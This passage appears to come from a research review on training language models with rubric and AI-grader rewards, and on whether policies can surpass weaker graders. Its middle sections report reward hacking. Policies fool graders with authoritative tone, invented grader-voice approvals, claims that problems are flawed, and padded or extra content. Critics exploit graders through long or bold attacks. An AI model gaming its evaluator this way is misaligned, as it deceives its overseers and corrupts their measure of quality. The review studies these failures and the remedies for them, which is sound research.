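where $z_i$ is the grader's verdict on which answer is better by criterion $i$, $w_i$ is the criterion's general weight and $\alpha_i(x)$ is its relevance to the prompt. A positive total favours $a$. After each round of fitting, the method looked for pairs that it still got wrong or nearly wrong, and added criteria to separate them. For a new prompt, it uses the six most relevant criteria.

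This method raised GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy on RubricBench from 59.0% with its own rubrics to 82.8%, nearly the 83.1% it reached with human rubrics. Nobody had to write a rubric, but the method still depended on tens of thousands of human choices.

The test may also overstate how well the learned criteria generalise. RubricBench takes some of its pairs from HelpSteer3, the same collection that Sun and colleagues used for training. They removed training examples that shared text with the test, but the model could still learn the preferences of the people who compared the answers from the remaining examples. On safety questions, where the right behaviour is sometimes to refuse, the learned criteria scored 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for human rubrics.

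### Can a policy exceed the rubric's author?

A rubric's author does not have to write an answer that meets every criterion, so a policy can surpass the author as well as the grader. A doctor might list ten things that a good answer about acidosis should contain, but include only six of them when answering in a hurry. A policy could also learn from authors with different expertise. For example, a policy trained on the rubrics of all the HealthBench physicians might answer questions across their specialties better than any one of them, though not better than the whole group together.

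Several experts can also contribute to one rubric. Suppose a perfect answer makes ten points, and each expert independently has a 60% chance of thinking of each point. One expert covers six points on average. A rubric that combines three experts' lists includes each point with probability $1-0.4^3=93.6\%$, so it covers about 9.4 points on average. A policy that meets the whole rubric would usually beat every expert who contributed to it.

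Combining experts' lists also combines their mistakes. If each of three experts has a 10% chance of adding a particular wrong criterion, the combined rubric has a 27% chance of including it. Keeping only the criteria that at least two experts propose reduces this to 2.8%, but the rubric then covers only about 6.5 of the ten points, barely more than one expert does alone. Experts with similar training also tend to overlook the same things. If none of them would think of two of the ten points, adding more experts cannot bring the rubric above eight.

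*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of combining several views to rubrics written by a single model. Its training method has four steps.

1. The model writes eight rubrics for the same question.
2. Another language model writes an answer guided by each rubric.
3. That model then scores every answer with every rubric.
4. A rubric earns a higher reward if the answer it guided scores well under all the rubrics.

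If $s_{ij}$ is the score of answer $i$ under rubric $j$, and $P_j$ is the highest possible score under that rubric, the main reward for rubric $i$ is the average of $s_{ij}/P_j$ over all $m$ valid rubrics:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

The method can therefore combine points that appear in only some of the model's rubrics, but it cannot add a point that the model never generates.

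The researchers used expert rubrics to rank eight models' answers to 700 questions in medicine, finance, law and research. They measured how closely model-written rubrics reproduced these rankings, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no relationship. The average was 0.45 for rubrics from their 8-billion-parameter model and 0.43 for rubrics from GPT-5.2. A small model can therefore learn to write rubrics about as well as a much larger one, although this model had first learned from about 207,000 existing examples.

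Both did worse when the researchers kept only the three answers to each question that scored highest under the expert rubric. The correlation fell to 0.21 for the 8B model and 0.17 for GPT-5.2. The 8B model's rubrics put one of the experts' top answers first 55% of the time, while a random choice would do so at least a third of the time. Some decline is expected because strong answers differ less, and the expert rubrics may not rank them reliably either. But if these rubrics were used to train a policy that already writes strong answers, the rewards would only loosely follow the experts' criteria, and such a policy depends most on small differences in quality.

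## What happens when a weaker grader trains a model on questions with known answers?

On questions with known answers, researchers can train a policy only on a grader's verdicts, then measure the policy's accuracy against the answer key. They can then see whether the policy surpasses its grader without relying on a reference grader that also makes mistakes. A second run with the answer key as the reward shows how much the same policy could have gained from perfect grading.

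Most of these experiments use no rubric. The grader sees a question and an answer and decides whether the answer is right, using only its own knowledge. This is harder for a weak grader than grading with a rubric, which can supply the facts. But it is easier in another way, because a number or a name is either right or wrong, while a medical answer can be good in some respects and bad in others.

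### A weaker grader on competition mathematics

The clearest case of a trained model surpassing its grader comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the AIME mathematics competition. The grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that did not change during training. It judged each solution eight times, and the reward was the share of verdicts in the trained model's favour.

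The grader itself solved 66.7% of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below that but soon overtook the grader. The table shows the policy's highest accuracy with each of three rewards. The last column shows the performance gap recovered, using the grader's accuracy as the starting point.

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 72.6% | 56% |
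| Grader helped by a critic | 74.7% | 76% |
| Answer key | 77.3% | 100% |

For the grader alone, the calculation is $(72.63-66.70)/(77.30-66.70)=0.56$. Kenton and colleagues report a recovery of 45% for the version with a critic, but they measure from the 72.6% achieved with the grader alone. Their 45% therefore measures what the critic added, whereas the table shows how far the policy surpassed its grader.

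The policy therefore surpassed its grader in answering ability, and the 6-point difference is too large to be chance. How much the grader contributed is less clear. The policy came from a more capable class of model and had previously received only supervised training, so it probably had unused ability. The result shows that the weaker model's verdicts were accurate enough to bring out much of that ability.

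The gain did not last. As training with the grader alone continued, the reward kept rising while the policy's accuracy fell, and the grader's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. Kenton and colleagues found that the policy had learned to use authoritative language, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. It also added comments to its solutions in the voice of the grader or of an approving reviewer. It did this about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. Meanwhile, the grader's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

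One problem from late in training shows how such a solution can succeed. During the day, a boss puts letters 1 to 9, in that order, on top of a secretary's pile, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. At lunch, a colleague learns only that letter 8 is done. The task is to find how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The policy counted each of letters 1 to 7 as either still on the pile or not, which gives $2^7=128$ possibilities. It then wrote approvals of this argument from an imaginary judge and critic. The grader repeated the argument and accepted it.

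The solution assumes that letter 9 is waiting on top of the pile when the afternoon's typing starts. In fact the secretary may have typed it before lunch, or the boss may deliver it at any point in the afternoon. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can fit into the order in $k+1$ places or be missing from it, so the correct count is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

With a rubric that stated the answer, the grader could have rejected the solution without noticing the false assumption.

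Persuading the grader also seems to generalise more easily than solving mathematics. When the answer key supplied the reward, the policy did much better on the training problems than on new ones. The gap in reward was smaller when the grader supplied it. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the grader may have much the same weakness on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a trick that works on a small share of the training prompts could spread to the rest.

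They also tried two remedies that needed fewer resources. In one, the grader compared two solutions instead of judging one, and the policy learned to exploit it even faster. In the other, the policy had to divide its solution into short numbered steps for the grader to check one by one, but accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster than before. This failure isn't direct evidence against rubrics, which divide the grading standard rather than the solution, but it does show that giving a weak grader smaller pieces to check doesn't automatically make it reliable.

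### Giving the grader a critic

In the version with a critic, a copy of the policy argues against each solution before the grader decides. This is a simple form of debate, which researchers have proposed for supervising models more capable than their supervisors. If the policy's reward is $r$, the critic's is $1-r$, so the critic earns more when it persuades the grader to reject a solution. The same model plays both roles and is trained on both. After training, the developer uses only the model's first answer.

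The critic raised peak accuracy by about 2 percentage points, but its main benefit was that accuracy levelled off near the peak instead of falling. The grader's verdicts also stayed close to their initial accuracy for much longer. Training was slower, partly because only half of each batch went to improving the solutions.

The critic had to learn along with the policy. In early trials, using a fixed critic gave no better results than using the grader alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) suggests that the critic must also be better than the grader at telling right answers from wrong ones. When Kenton and colleagues trained the critic with the answer key to classify solutions, it learned reasonably well, but it progressed much more slowly when it had to convince the grader of the right verdict. Part of the limit therefore lies in the grader, which may not accept a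 correct argument.

The critic can exploit the grader too. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed in early experiments that didn't limit the length of the critic's visible text. The critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this, but they also leave the critic little room to explain a subtle error. Even with the limits, the critic used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities in the question.

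Kenton and colleagues then weakened the grader by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The policy learned to fool this grader sooner than the normal one. One critique helped, and letting the policy reply to the critique helped more, bringing its accuracy close to what it had reached with the normal grader and a single critique. The arguments were often poor, since the critic invented quotations and the policy responded with accusations. Kenton and colleagues do not know exactly why the method works, and they have tested it only on mathematics.

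### Small policies on school mathematics

In a similar experiment with much smaller models, the policies did not surpass their graders. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. The experiment covered 12 pairings of these policies with eight graders, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The graders gave yes-or-no verdicts without writing out any reasoning.

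The table shows accuracy on 200 new problems after 150 steps of training, for the four graders that Wang used with both policies. The arrows show how the share of these answers that the grader accepted changed over the same period.

| Source of the reward | Accuracy, 0.5B policy | Accepted | Accuracy, 1.5B policy | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33% | | 61% | |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 9% | 68% → 100% | 43% | 78% → 99% |
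| Llama 3.2 3B | 11% | 60% → 91% | 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 25% | 57% → 91% | 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33% | 47% → 58% | 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Answer key | 32% | | 65% | |

Across all 12 combinations, the average accuracy over repeated runs never rose by more than 4 percentage points at any stage, which is within the range of chance for 200 problems. With most graders, it fell. Two graders, Qwen2.5 1.5B (60.5%) and Qwen3 0.6B (58.5%), solved about as many of these problems as the larger policy did before training (61%). After training, the policy solved 43% with Qwen2.5 1.5B as its grader and 46.5% with Qwen3 0.6B.

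Most of the wrong solutions that the graders accepted contained ordinary mistakes. In one, Randy draws 5 pictures, Peter 8 and Quincy 28, and the policy gets every step right until it adds these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter grader accepted the answer.

The runs with the answer key make these results weaker evidence against the graders. On a larger set of 500 problems, exact rewards raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points and the 0.5B policy's by 2.2 points, and the smaller gain could be chance. The smaller policy therefore had little to gain from any grader in such a short run. We can attribute the lack of improvement to the graders only for the larger policy, and even there, 200 problems are too few to rule out a small gain. The large falls in accuracy are much firmer evidence.

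Wang's figures above use the policy's most likely answer to each problem. When the policies instead sampled answers with some randomness, as they do in training, 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B grader raised accuracy by 13 points for the smaller policy and 23 for the larger one. Their most likely answers had hardly changed. The policies had mainly learned to give their usual answer more consistently, and early training with the answer key had the same effect. A user who receives one sampled answer would still benefit, but a policy can improve in this way without the grader teaching it to solve new problems. Some of the gain in the competition mathematics experiment may be of this kind.

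Wang mainly asked what determines how quickly and how thoroughly a policy learns to fool its grader. It could be the capability gap between the two, in which case a grader further ahead of its policy should take longer to fool, or it could be only the grader's own accuracy. To separate these explanations, Wang compared pairs for which they predict different results. The 3B grader was further ahead of the 0.5B policy than the 7B grader was of the 1.5B policy, but the 7B grader was slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the capability gap were what mattered, the 3B grader should have taken at least as long to fool as the 7B grader, but its policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner.

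Over all 12 combinations, graders that started out more accurate were fooled less (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation with the capability gap was only −0.30, but 12 combinations are too few to show that accuracy matters more than the gap. Only one grader was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well, so the experiment provides little evidence about graders that are clearly weaker. Grader size was also a poor predictor across model families. Among graders with 7 to 8 billion parameters, a Qwen grader eventually accepted 37% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers that it would have rejected at the start, compared with 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo.

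### Graders that do not use what they know

A grader may fail to catch a wrong answer to a problem it could solve. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), Qwen3 models graded their own answers to GSM8K and learned from the verdicts. The models had to answer in a format that left no room for reasoning, which kept their accuracy low. After two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 94% of its own answers, up from 72%, but its accuracy stayed at about 20%. With the answer key as the reward, the same method raised accuracy by 3 points.

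The model could have done much better as a grader. When it solved the problems separately, with room to reason, it correctly answered about 93% of those it had got wrong in the restricted format. But when it saw a wrong answer first and was told to work out the solution and compare, it accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to commit to its own solution before using the proposed one, it accepted only 1.2%. Seeing an answer first seems to have biased the model's own reasoning towards it.

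Zhou also derives a limit on the false credit that a grader gives if it solves the problem first and accepts only answers that match its own. Such a grader accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so

$$\text{false credit rate}\;\le\;1-\text{the grader's own accuracy}$$

where both rates refer to problems that the policy got wrong. The limit assumes that the grader reaches its solution independently of the policy's answer.

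If the grader solves each problem itself before grading, the policy can earn a reward on problems the grader consistently gets wrong only by making the same mistake. Solving first is therefore a good defence when the grader is the stronger model, or when it has time to reason and the policy does not, but a poor one when the grader is truly weaker.

### What a policy takes to new questions

A policy can use a method it learned on one math problem to solve another, but knowing the capital of one country doesn't reveal the capital of the next. Yue and Vance (2026) studied what a policy learns from its grader about facts in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. Over 814 training runs, they trained two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer earned 0 and "I don't know" earned 0.5, so the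 best strategy was to answer only when the answer was more likely right than wrong.

The graders included the answer key, several open models of about the policy's size, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. The table shows results for PopQA, a set of questions about well-known people, places and works. Scores range from 0 to 100 and apply the same reward scheme to new questions, using the true answers. The last two columns use a separate set of questions about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, and show how many capitals the policy could name before training but refused to name afterwards.

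| Source of the reward | Score, Qwen policy | Score, Llama policy | Capitals refused, Qwen | Capitals refused, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 65.3 | 80.7 | | |
| Answer key | 71.4 | 83.7 | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.8 | 84.2 | 0% | 0% |
| Policy's own majority vote | 71.2 | 82.9 | 9% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, lenient | 65.5 | 81.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, strict | 66.9 | 69.0 | 82% | 98% |

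Training with a knowledgeable grader improved the scores mostly by teaching the policies to do in one attempt what they could already do in 32, not by teaching them many facts. Before training, they could score about as well by taking a vote among 32 answers to each question and replying "I don't know" when the answers disagreed too much. Yue and Vance also followed individual questions and estimated that the grader's knowledge added about one corrected answer per hundred new questions.

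The policy's own votes could therefore replace the grader. Before training, the policy answered each training question 32 times. If at least 20 of its answers agreed, that answer became the key. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. Across two policies and three sets of questions, training this way scored an average of 0.2 points below training with the true answer key, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It did worse in one case, where the Qwen policy was overconfident and its answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 agreed. So a developer needs some questions with known answers to choose how many votes must agree.

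This is strong evidence that training with a weak grader brings out ability the policy already has. It also implies a limit on what a policy can learn from a grader that knows more. The physicians' knowledge in a medical rubric may carry over just as little, so a policy trained on one rare disease may learn hardly anything about another.

The graders' mistakes about single answers did not spread much either. Lenient graders rewarded some wrong answers, and the policies learned to repeat them on the training questions, but only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. The effect was much broader when a grader rejected most of the correct answers in a category. The training set contained 12 questions about capitals of former states that the Llama policy answered correctly. The strict Qwen grader rejected 11 of those answers, and the trained policy then refused to answer 98% of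 the questions about other former-state capitals, not in the training set, that it could answer before training. It still answered nearly all questions about the capitals of present-day states.

To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance set the verdicts on those 12 answers by hand and left everything else unchanged. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key did, the Llama policy refused 5% of the unseen capitals when all 12 verdicts were right and 90% when all 12 were wrong. When they prevented the policy trained by the strict Qwen grader from saying "I don't know", it gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused, so it had not forgotten most of them.

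Llama policies trained by strict graders also refused to give 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that their own grader would have accepted. In this category, the policies did worse than they had before training and worse than their graders. A majority vote of five graders did not prevent the loss, because all five were uncertain about the same answers. The loss did not show up in overall accuracy or in the total number of refusals.

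The policy also picked up the grader's preferences about the form of answers. When trained with a grader built on OLMo, the Llama policy began answering one set of questions in full sentences, and about a third of its previously wrong answers became correct.

A rubric grader could cause a similar loss in medicine. If it rejected every recommendation for a partial correction of acidosis, the policy might stop giving cautious doses for other conditions too. Yue and Vance did not show that this happens in longer answers. They looked for a similar effect in a test of when models should refuse requests, but the graders' rejections were not concentrated in particular categories, so the test did not settle the question. Their reward for "I don't know" also gave the policy an easy alternative to any answer the grader was likely to reject. Most rubrics have no such option, though a policy could still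 avoid rejection by giving vague advice.

### Too generous or too strict?

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) compares both directions of error in a task where a computer can calculate the true reward for partly correct answers. The model being trained has 4 billion parameters and explains why a security system allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and the computer can determine exactly which ones were enough to decide the outcome.

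The true score depends on precision $P$, the share of the cited features that matter, and recall $R$, how completely the answer covers a sufficient reason. Apart from small penalties, it is

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If three features determine the outcome and the policy cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those three, precision is $3/8$, recall is 1 and the score is about 0.55.

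The researchers trained the policy with the exact score and with seven kinds of flawed grader. The table shows the policy's true score on new cases after 150 steps. Where an entry has two figures, each comes from a separate run.

| Grader | True score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 |
| Exact score | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Language model (Claude Haiku) that identifies the cited features | 0.87 |
| Outdated copy of the rules | 0.88, 0.84 |
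| Cannot tell some similar features apart | 0.84, 0.81 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough | 0.67, 0.64 |
| Checks only recall | 0.69 |
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.71 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.82 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.64 |

The graders that checked only sufficiency or recall gave too much credit because neither checked for unnecessary features. The policy learned to cite more of them, and its true score fell below the starting point while its reward approached the maximum. Almost every answer got the decision right, so the grader that checked only the decision usually gave all the answers in a group the same reward, and the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps.

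A rubric that only lists things to include has the same weakness as the recall grader, so it also needs criteria that penalise irrelevant or contradictory content.

Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each grader's selection error $s$, which is how often it prefers the worse of two explanations. They then compared $s$ with the damage, meaning how far the policy ended below one trained on the exact score. If $u$ is the share of training steps with any difference in reward to learn from, the damage was roughly

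$$\beta\,s\,u$$

with $\beta=1.81$ for graders that scored too high on average and 0.77 for those that scored too low. With $s=0.2$ and $u=0.6$, for example, the expected damage is 0.22 for a generous grader and 0.09 for a strict one. Excess credit was therefore about 2.3 times as harmful for the same amount of misranking.

That ratio measures harm per unit of selection error, not total harm. Random errors on 30% of features did as much damage as the generous graders, though the graders with random errors gave scores that were too low on average. In theory, random errors at a constant rate slow learning rather than cause decline, but here errors in individual features distort a combined score, and the policy trained for only 150 steps.

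The researchers repeated much of the experiment with different software and models. Generous graders again did more harm for a given selection error, this time by a factor of 3.2, but the plausible range was 1.0 to 10.5. The grader that checked only sufficiency caused damage of between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

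Selection error was still a useful warning, and measuring it required no training. Claude Haiku misranked only 9% of pairs, and training with it as the grader did no measurable harm, although that was a single run. The outdated rules gave scores far from the true ones but mostly ranked answers correctly, and they did no harm either. Egashira and colleagues call for diagnostics that can identify systematic errors, and they name rubric-based rewards as an important place to test them. Selection error is a promising candidate, but measuring it in expert fields requires someone who knows which answer in each pair is better.

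These results seem to conflict with those on factual questions, where strict graders did the most lasting damage. One explanation is that grading errors do the most harm when they involve a behavior the policy can easily repeat on new questions. Citing extra features and refusing questions about former states are both such behaviors, but giving a wrong answer to one particular question is not. The harm also depends on what else earns a reward. Excess credit rewards a bad habit, while an unfair rejection does the most harm when the policy has a safe alternative such as "I don't know".

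### Why the results differ

Unused ability probably explains much of the difference between the two main mathematics experiments. When trained with the answer key, the Gemini policy ended more than 10 points above its grader, so even an imperfect grader had a lot of ability to bring out. Wang's larger policy gained only 5.4 points from training with the answer key, and the smaller one had no clear gain. A weak grader can hardly bring out ability that exact rewards do not. Larger policies may have more unused ability, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of size.

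The graders also worked under different conditions. Kenton and colleagues let their grader reason at length and averaged eight verdicts, while Wang's had to answer immediately. When Kenton and colleagues removed the reasoning, the policy fooled their grader sooner. Zhou's results similarly suggest that how a grader reaches its verdict can matter as much as what it knows. But using a much larger grader doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter grader trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics without reference answers. On hard problems, the policy still did worse than one trained with the answer key. The grader gave answers to those problems an average 28% chance of being right, but only 17% were right. The comparison rests on one run, and accuracy was still rising when it ended.

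The type of task affects which improvements can carry over to other questions. A policy trained on mathematics can reuse methods, so a grader that judges only some problems correctly may still improve the policy's answers to others. On factual questions, the policy can mainly carry over its sense of when it is likely to be right and its habits in presenting answers. Expert questions in medicine and science need both facts and reasoning. A policy trained on them might surpass its grader at applying what it knows, such as checking a dose against a patient's weight, while learning few new facts.

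The results also depend on how long training runs and how much the policy is allowed to change. Yue and Vance trained for only 120 steps, with a KL penalty. When they removed the penalty, 22% to 94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two runs with a lenient grader the Llama policy's accuracy fell by half. Wang used no penalty, which may have contributed to the steep falls in accuracy. The Gemini policy ends at its peak of 72.6% only if training stops at that point, which Kenton and colleagues could identify because they had an answer key. A developer who saw only the grader's scores would have had no reason to stop there, because the scores were still rising.

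## Have rubric-trained models outdone their graders in expert work?

In mathematics and trivia, an answer key can show whether a trained model has surpassed its grader. Most expert work has no answer key, so the grader has to answer the same prompts as the trained model, without seeing the rubric, and someone better qualified than either has to compare the answers. Few experiments do both, because researchers usually use the grader only for scoring.

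When the grader is a frozen copy of the starting model, a policy that beats the starting model also beats the grader, which meets the first requirement. With any other grader, the two comparisons can give different results. A policy that starts out weaker than its grader can improve a lot and still finish below it. If the policy was already stronger before training, the relevant test is whether training improves it further.

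### Who can compare the answers?

The second requirement is hardest to meet for the strongest models. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) studies how much a language model can help measure a model that may be better than itself.

Dorner and colleagues prove that marking two newer models by a judge's answers to yes-or-no questions always reverses their ranking if both get right every question the judge does. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. Both models also get those 80 right, and on the other 20, model A gets 5 right and model B gets 15. Their true scores are 85 and 95. Marked by the judge's answers, A scores 95, because it shares 15 of the judge's mistakes, and B scores 85, because it shares only 5.

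A developer can correct for the judge's bias by having experts check a random sample of its verdicts. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. Even with unlimited free verdicts from the judge, $n$ expert verdicts are then worth at most

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

expert verdicts without the judge. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ cannot exceed one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. The judge can therefore at most halve the number of expert verdicts a developer needs.

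The saving is often smaller. Suppose a model's answers and the judge's verdicts are both right 80% of the time. If the judge accepts as many wrong answers as it rejects right ones, $\rho^2$ is 0.14, and 100 expert verdicts combined with the judge's give an estimate as precise as 116 expert verdicts alone. If the judge never accepts a wrong answer, the equivalent number is 160. In tests with yes-or-no verdicts, the saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B.

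The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than the task, and rubrics are meant to make it so. A grader that is right about 90% of criteria can be very useful for measuring a policy that meets only half of them. But rubrics do not always make judging easy enough. On HealthBench, grader accuracy and the share of criteria met are closer, since physicians marked 77% of criteria as met and Rao and Callison-Burch's graders matched the physicians on only 70% to 80%.

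This result is about measurement, so a weak grader could still train a better model. But confirming the improvement takes expert judgement or, for policies well below the frontier, a stronger model.

### Research plans compared by experts

Goel and colleagues came closest to running the full test. Their policy and grader both started as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 25 machine-learning experts compared research plans the policy wrote before and after training. One goal was to design an automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Three experts judged the plans for each of 100 goals, with 45 minutes for each judgement, or 225 hours in total.

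| What the experts compared | Preferred the trained model's plan |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness | 70.0% |
| Meeting the goal's requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely research results | 73.4% |
| Soundness | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless complexity | 36.4% |

The experts preferred the trained model's plans by a clear margin, but the average quality score rose modestly, from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10, where 8 meant a clear plan with only minor mistakes. Length is unlikely to explain the preference, because the reward penalised plans over 750 words.

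This is good evidence that a policy can surpass its grader in answering ability, although the experts only read the plans and did not carry them out. The training also had some help from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, whose scores Goel and colleagues used to choose which version of the policy to test. They note that a developer training a frontier model would need human experts for this step.

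The grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, seemed a doubtful choice given how lenient it was in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison. Goel and colleagues also found that models of this size were too lenient, so they instructed the grader to list a plan's weaknesses before judging each criterion. This made it stricter and brought its judgments closer to those of stronger models.

The experts' lower ratings for clarity and feasibility count against the claim that the policy improved in ways its grader could not detect. The policy got worse where the grader judged poorly. The grader checked plans against seven general guidelines, including one about cost and effort, and rated the plans as more efficient as training went on. Claude rated them as less efficient, and the human experts also found them needlessly complex.

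In Goel and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick wrote the candidate rubrics from the full text of each paper, then wrote a reference plan using both the paper and the rubric. Claude graded these reference plans as satisfying 24.1% of the criteria. A 4-billion-parameter policy that saw neither the paper nor the rubric reached 29.7% after training. The policy therefore did better than Llama 4 Maverick's own plans, but those plans were a weak baseline. Goel and colleagues describe them as vague and missing many important details, so the policy may still be far from what a careful writer could produce with the same materials.

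The experiments with this smaller policy also compared graders of different strength. Claude scored every version.

| Grader | Steps | KL penalty | Criteria satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | | | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-4B (the starting policy) | 100 | yes | 21.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 200 | yes | 23.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 200 | no | 29.7% |

Training with the larger grader raised the policy's score by only 1.6 points over self-grading, and that run was twice as long, so the extra steps alone could explain the difference. Removing the KL penalty added 6.4 points. Grader strength was therefore not the main limit here. But Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters at a time, so the two graders may be closer in ability than their sizes suggest.

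Much of the improvement seems to be in general habits. When the grader used only the seven general guidelines, without criteria from the papers, the small policy still reached 20.9%. A larger policy trained on medical research goals scored 15% higher than the starting model on machine-learning goals, according to three frontier models. Goel and colleagues suggest that the training may draw out planning ability the model already had.

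The evidence from medicine and other sciences is weaker than the evidence from machine learning because it consists only of those three models' scores. The models also scored the trained policies higher than the starting model in these fields, but on plans that human experts had also judged, the models' majority vote agreed only loosely with the experts (a kappa of 0.297).

### A medical policy that tripled its grader's score

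The largest margin over a grader in an expert field comes from Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench conversations with the physicians' rubrics, then tested it on the 1,000 conversations in the Hard subset. In one version, the grader was a frozen copy of the starting model. In the others, the model being trained graded its own answers, so the grader changed during training. The table shows the test scores. GPT-4.1 scored the Qwen answers.

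| Model | Grader during training | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | | 0.147 |
| OpenAI o3 | | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Frozen starting copy | 0.446 |
| GPT-5 | | 0.462 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Current policy, less random verdicts | 0.486 |
| Qwen3-32B, trained | Current policy, more random verdicts | 0.500 |

The frozen grader's own answers scored 0.147, and the policy trained on its grades scored three times as high. On this measure, the policy was better than its grader at answering.

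Training hardly changed the model's grading accuracy, with macro F1 against physicians' verdicts rising from 0.670 to 0.675. GPT-4.1, the best grader that Ye and colleagues tested, reached 0.709. The starting model wrote poor answers to these questions but checked answers against a physician's rubric almost as well as GPT-4.1. The training relied on its checking, so its poor answers did not hold the policy back.

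When the current policy is the grader, there is no fixed grader to surpass, but we can still compare the trained model with its starting version. Ye and colleagues suggest that this method does better than using a frozen grader because the model's grading improves along with its answers, which improves the rewards. However, the grading improves only slightly. Some of the advantage over the frozen grader could also be chance, because the two versions with the current policy as grader scored 0.014 apart even though they differed only in how randomly it sampled its verdicts, which had almost no effect on accuracy in a separate test.

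A more accurate grader did not always train a better policy. Ye and colleagues added 1,000 of GPT-4.1's verdicts to the training data so that the model learned to grade as well as to answer. This raised the smaller Qwen3-8B's score from 0.354 to 0.380, with Qwen3-32B scoring the answers. The same addition lowered Qwen3-32B's score. They suspect that Qwen3-32B's grading was already good enough and that learning to grade interfered with learning to answer.

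The size of the main gain is uncertain because it depends on which model grades the answers. For the same untrained model, GPT-4.1 gave a score of 0.147, Kimi K2 0.250 and Qwen3-32B itself 0.288. The gap of 0.14 between the highest and lowest scores is about half the gain from training with the frozen grader. GPT-4.1 is the most accurate of the three, so it is the best reference grader, but it may still give extra credit to the style of answer that the policy learned.

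Answers in that style were much longer, growing during training until they reached the maximum length. Ye and colleagues found that they became more complete and took better account of the user's situation, but were less concise, clear and readable. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, even if a patient would find it less useful. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that a policy's score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria can rise while its score on criteria physicians agreed on falls below the untrained model's.

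The experiment gives little evidence about whether the model can surpass the physicians who wrote the rubrics. Even the best version earned only half of the available credit, and Ye and colleagues did not compare its answers with physicians' own. When they trained the model to imitate HealthBench's ideal answers, its score fell almost to zero. Similarly, when Goel and colleagues trained the small policy to imitate their reference plans, its score fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. In both cases, the policy learned far more from a grader no better than itself than from imitating answers that were meant to be good.

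### Comparing answers instead of scoring them

Motwani and colleagues also used a frozen copy of the starting model as the grader, but had it compare answers in pairs. If the policy writes $G$ answers to a prompt, the reward of answer $i$ for one criterion is the share of the other answers that it beats:

$$R_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} y_{ij}$$

where $y_{ij}$ is 1 if the grader prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ by that criterion, and 0 otherwise. An answer that beats five of seven others earns 0.71. A comparison can separate two answers that would get the same score on their own, but it costs more, since a group of eight answers requires 28 comparisons per criterion.

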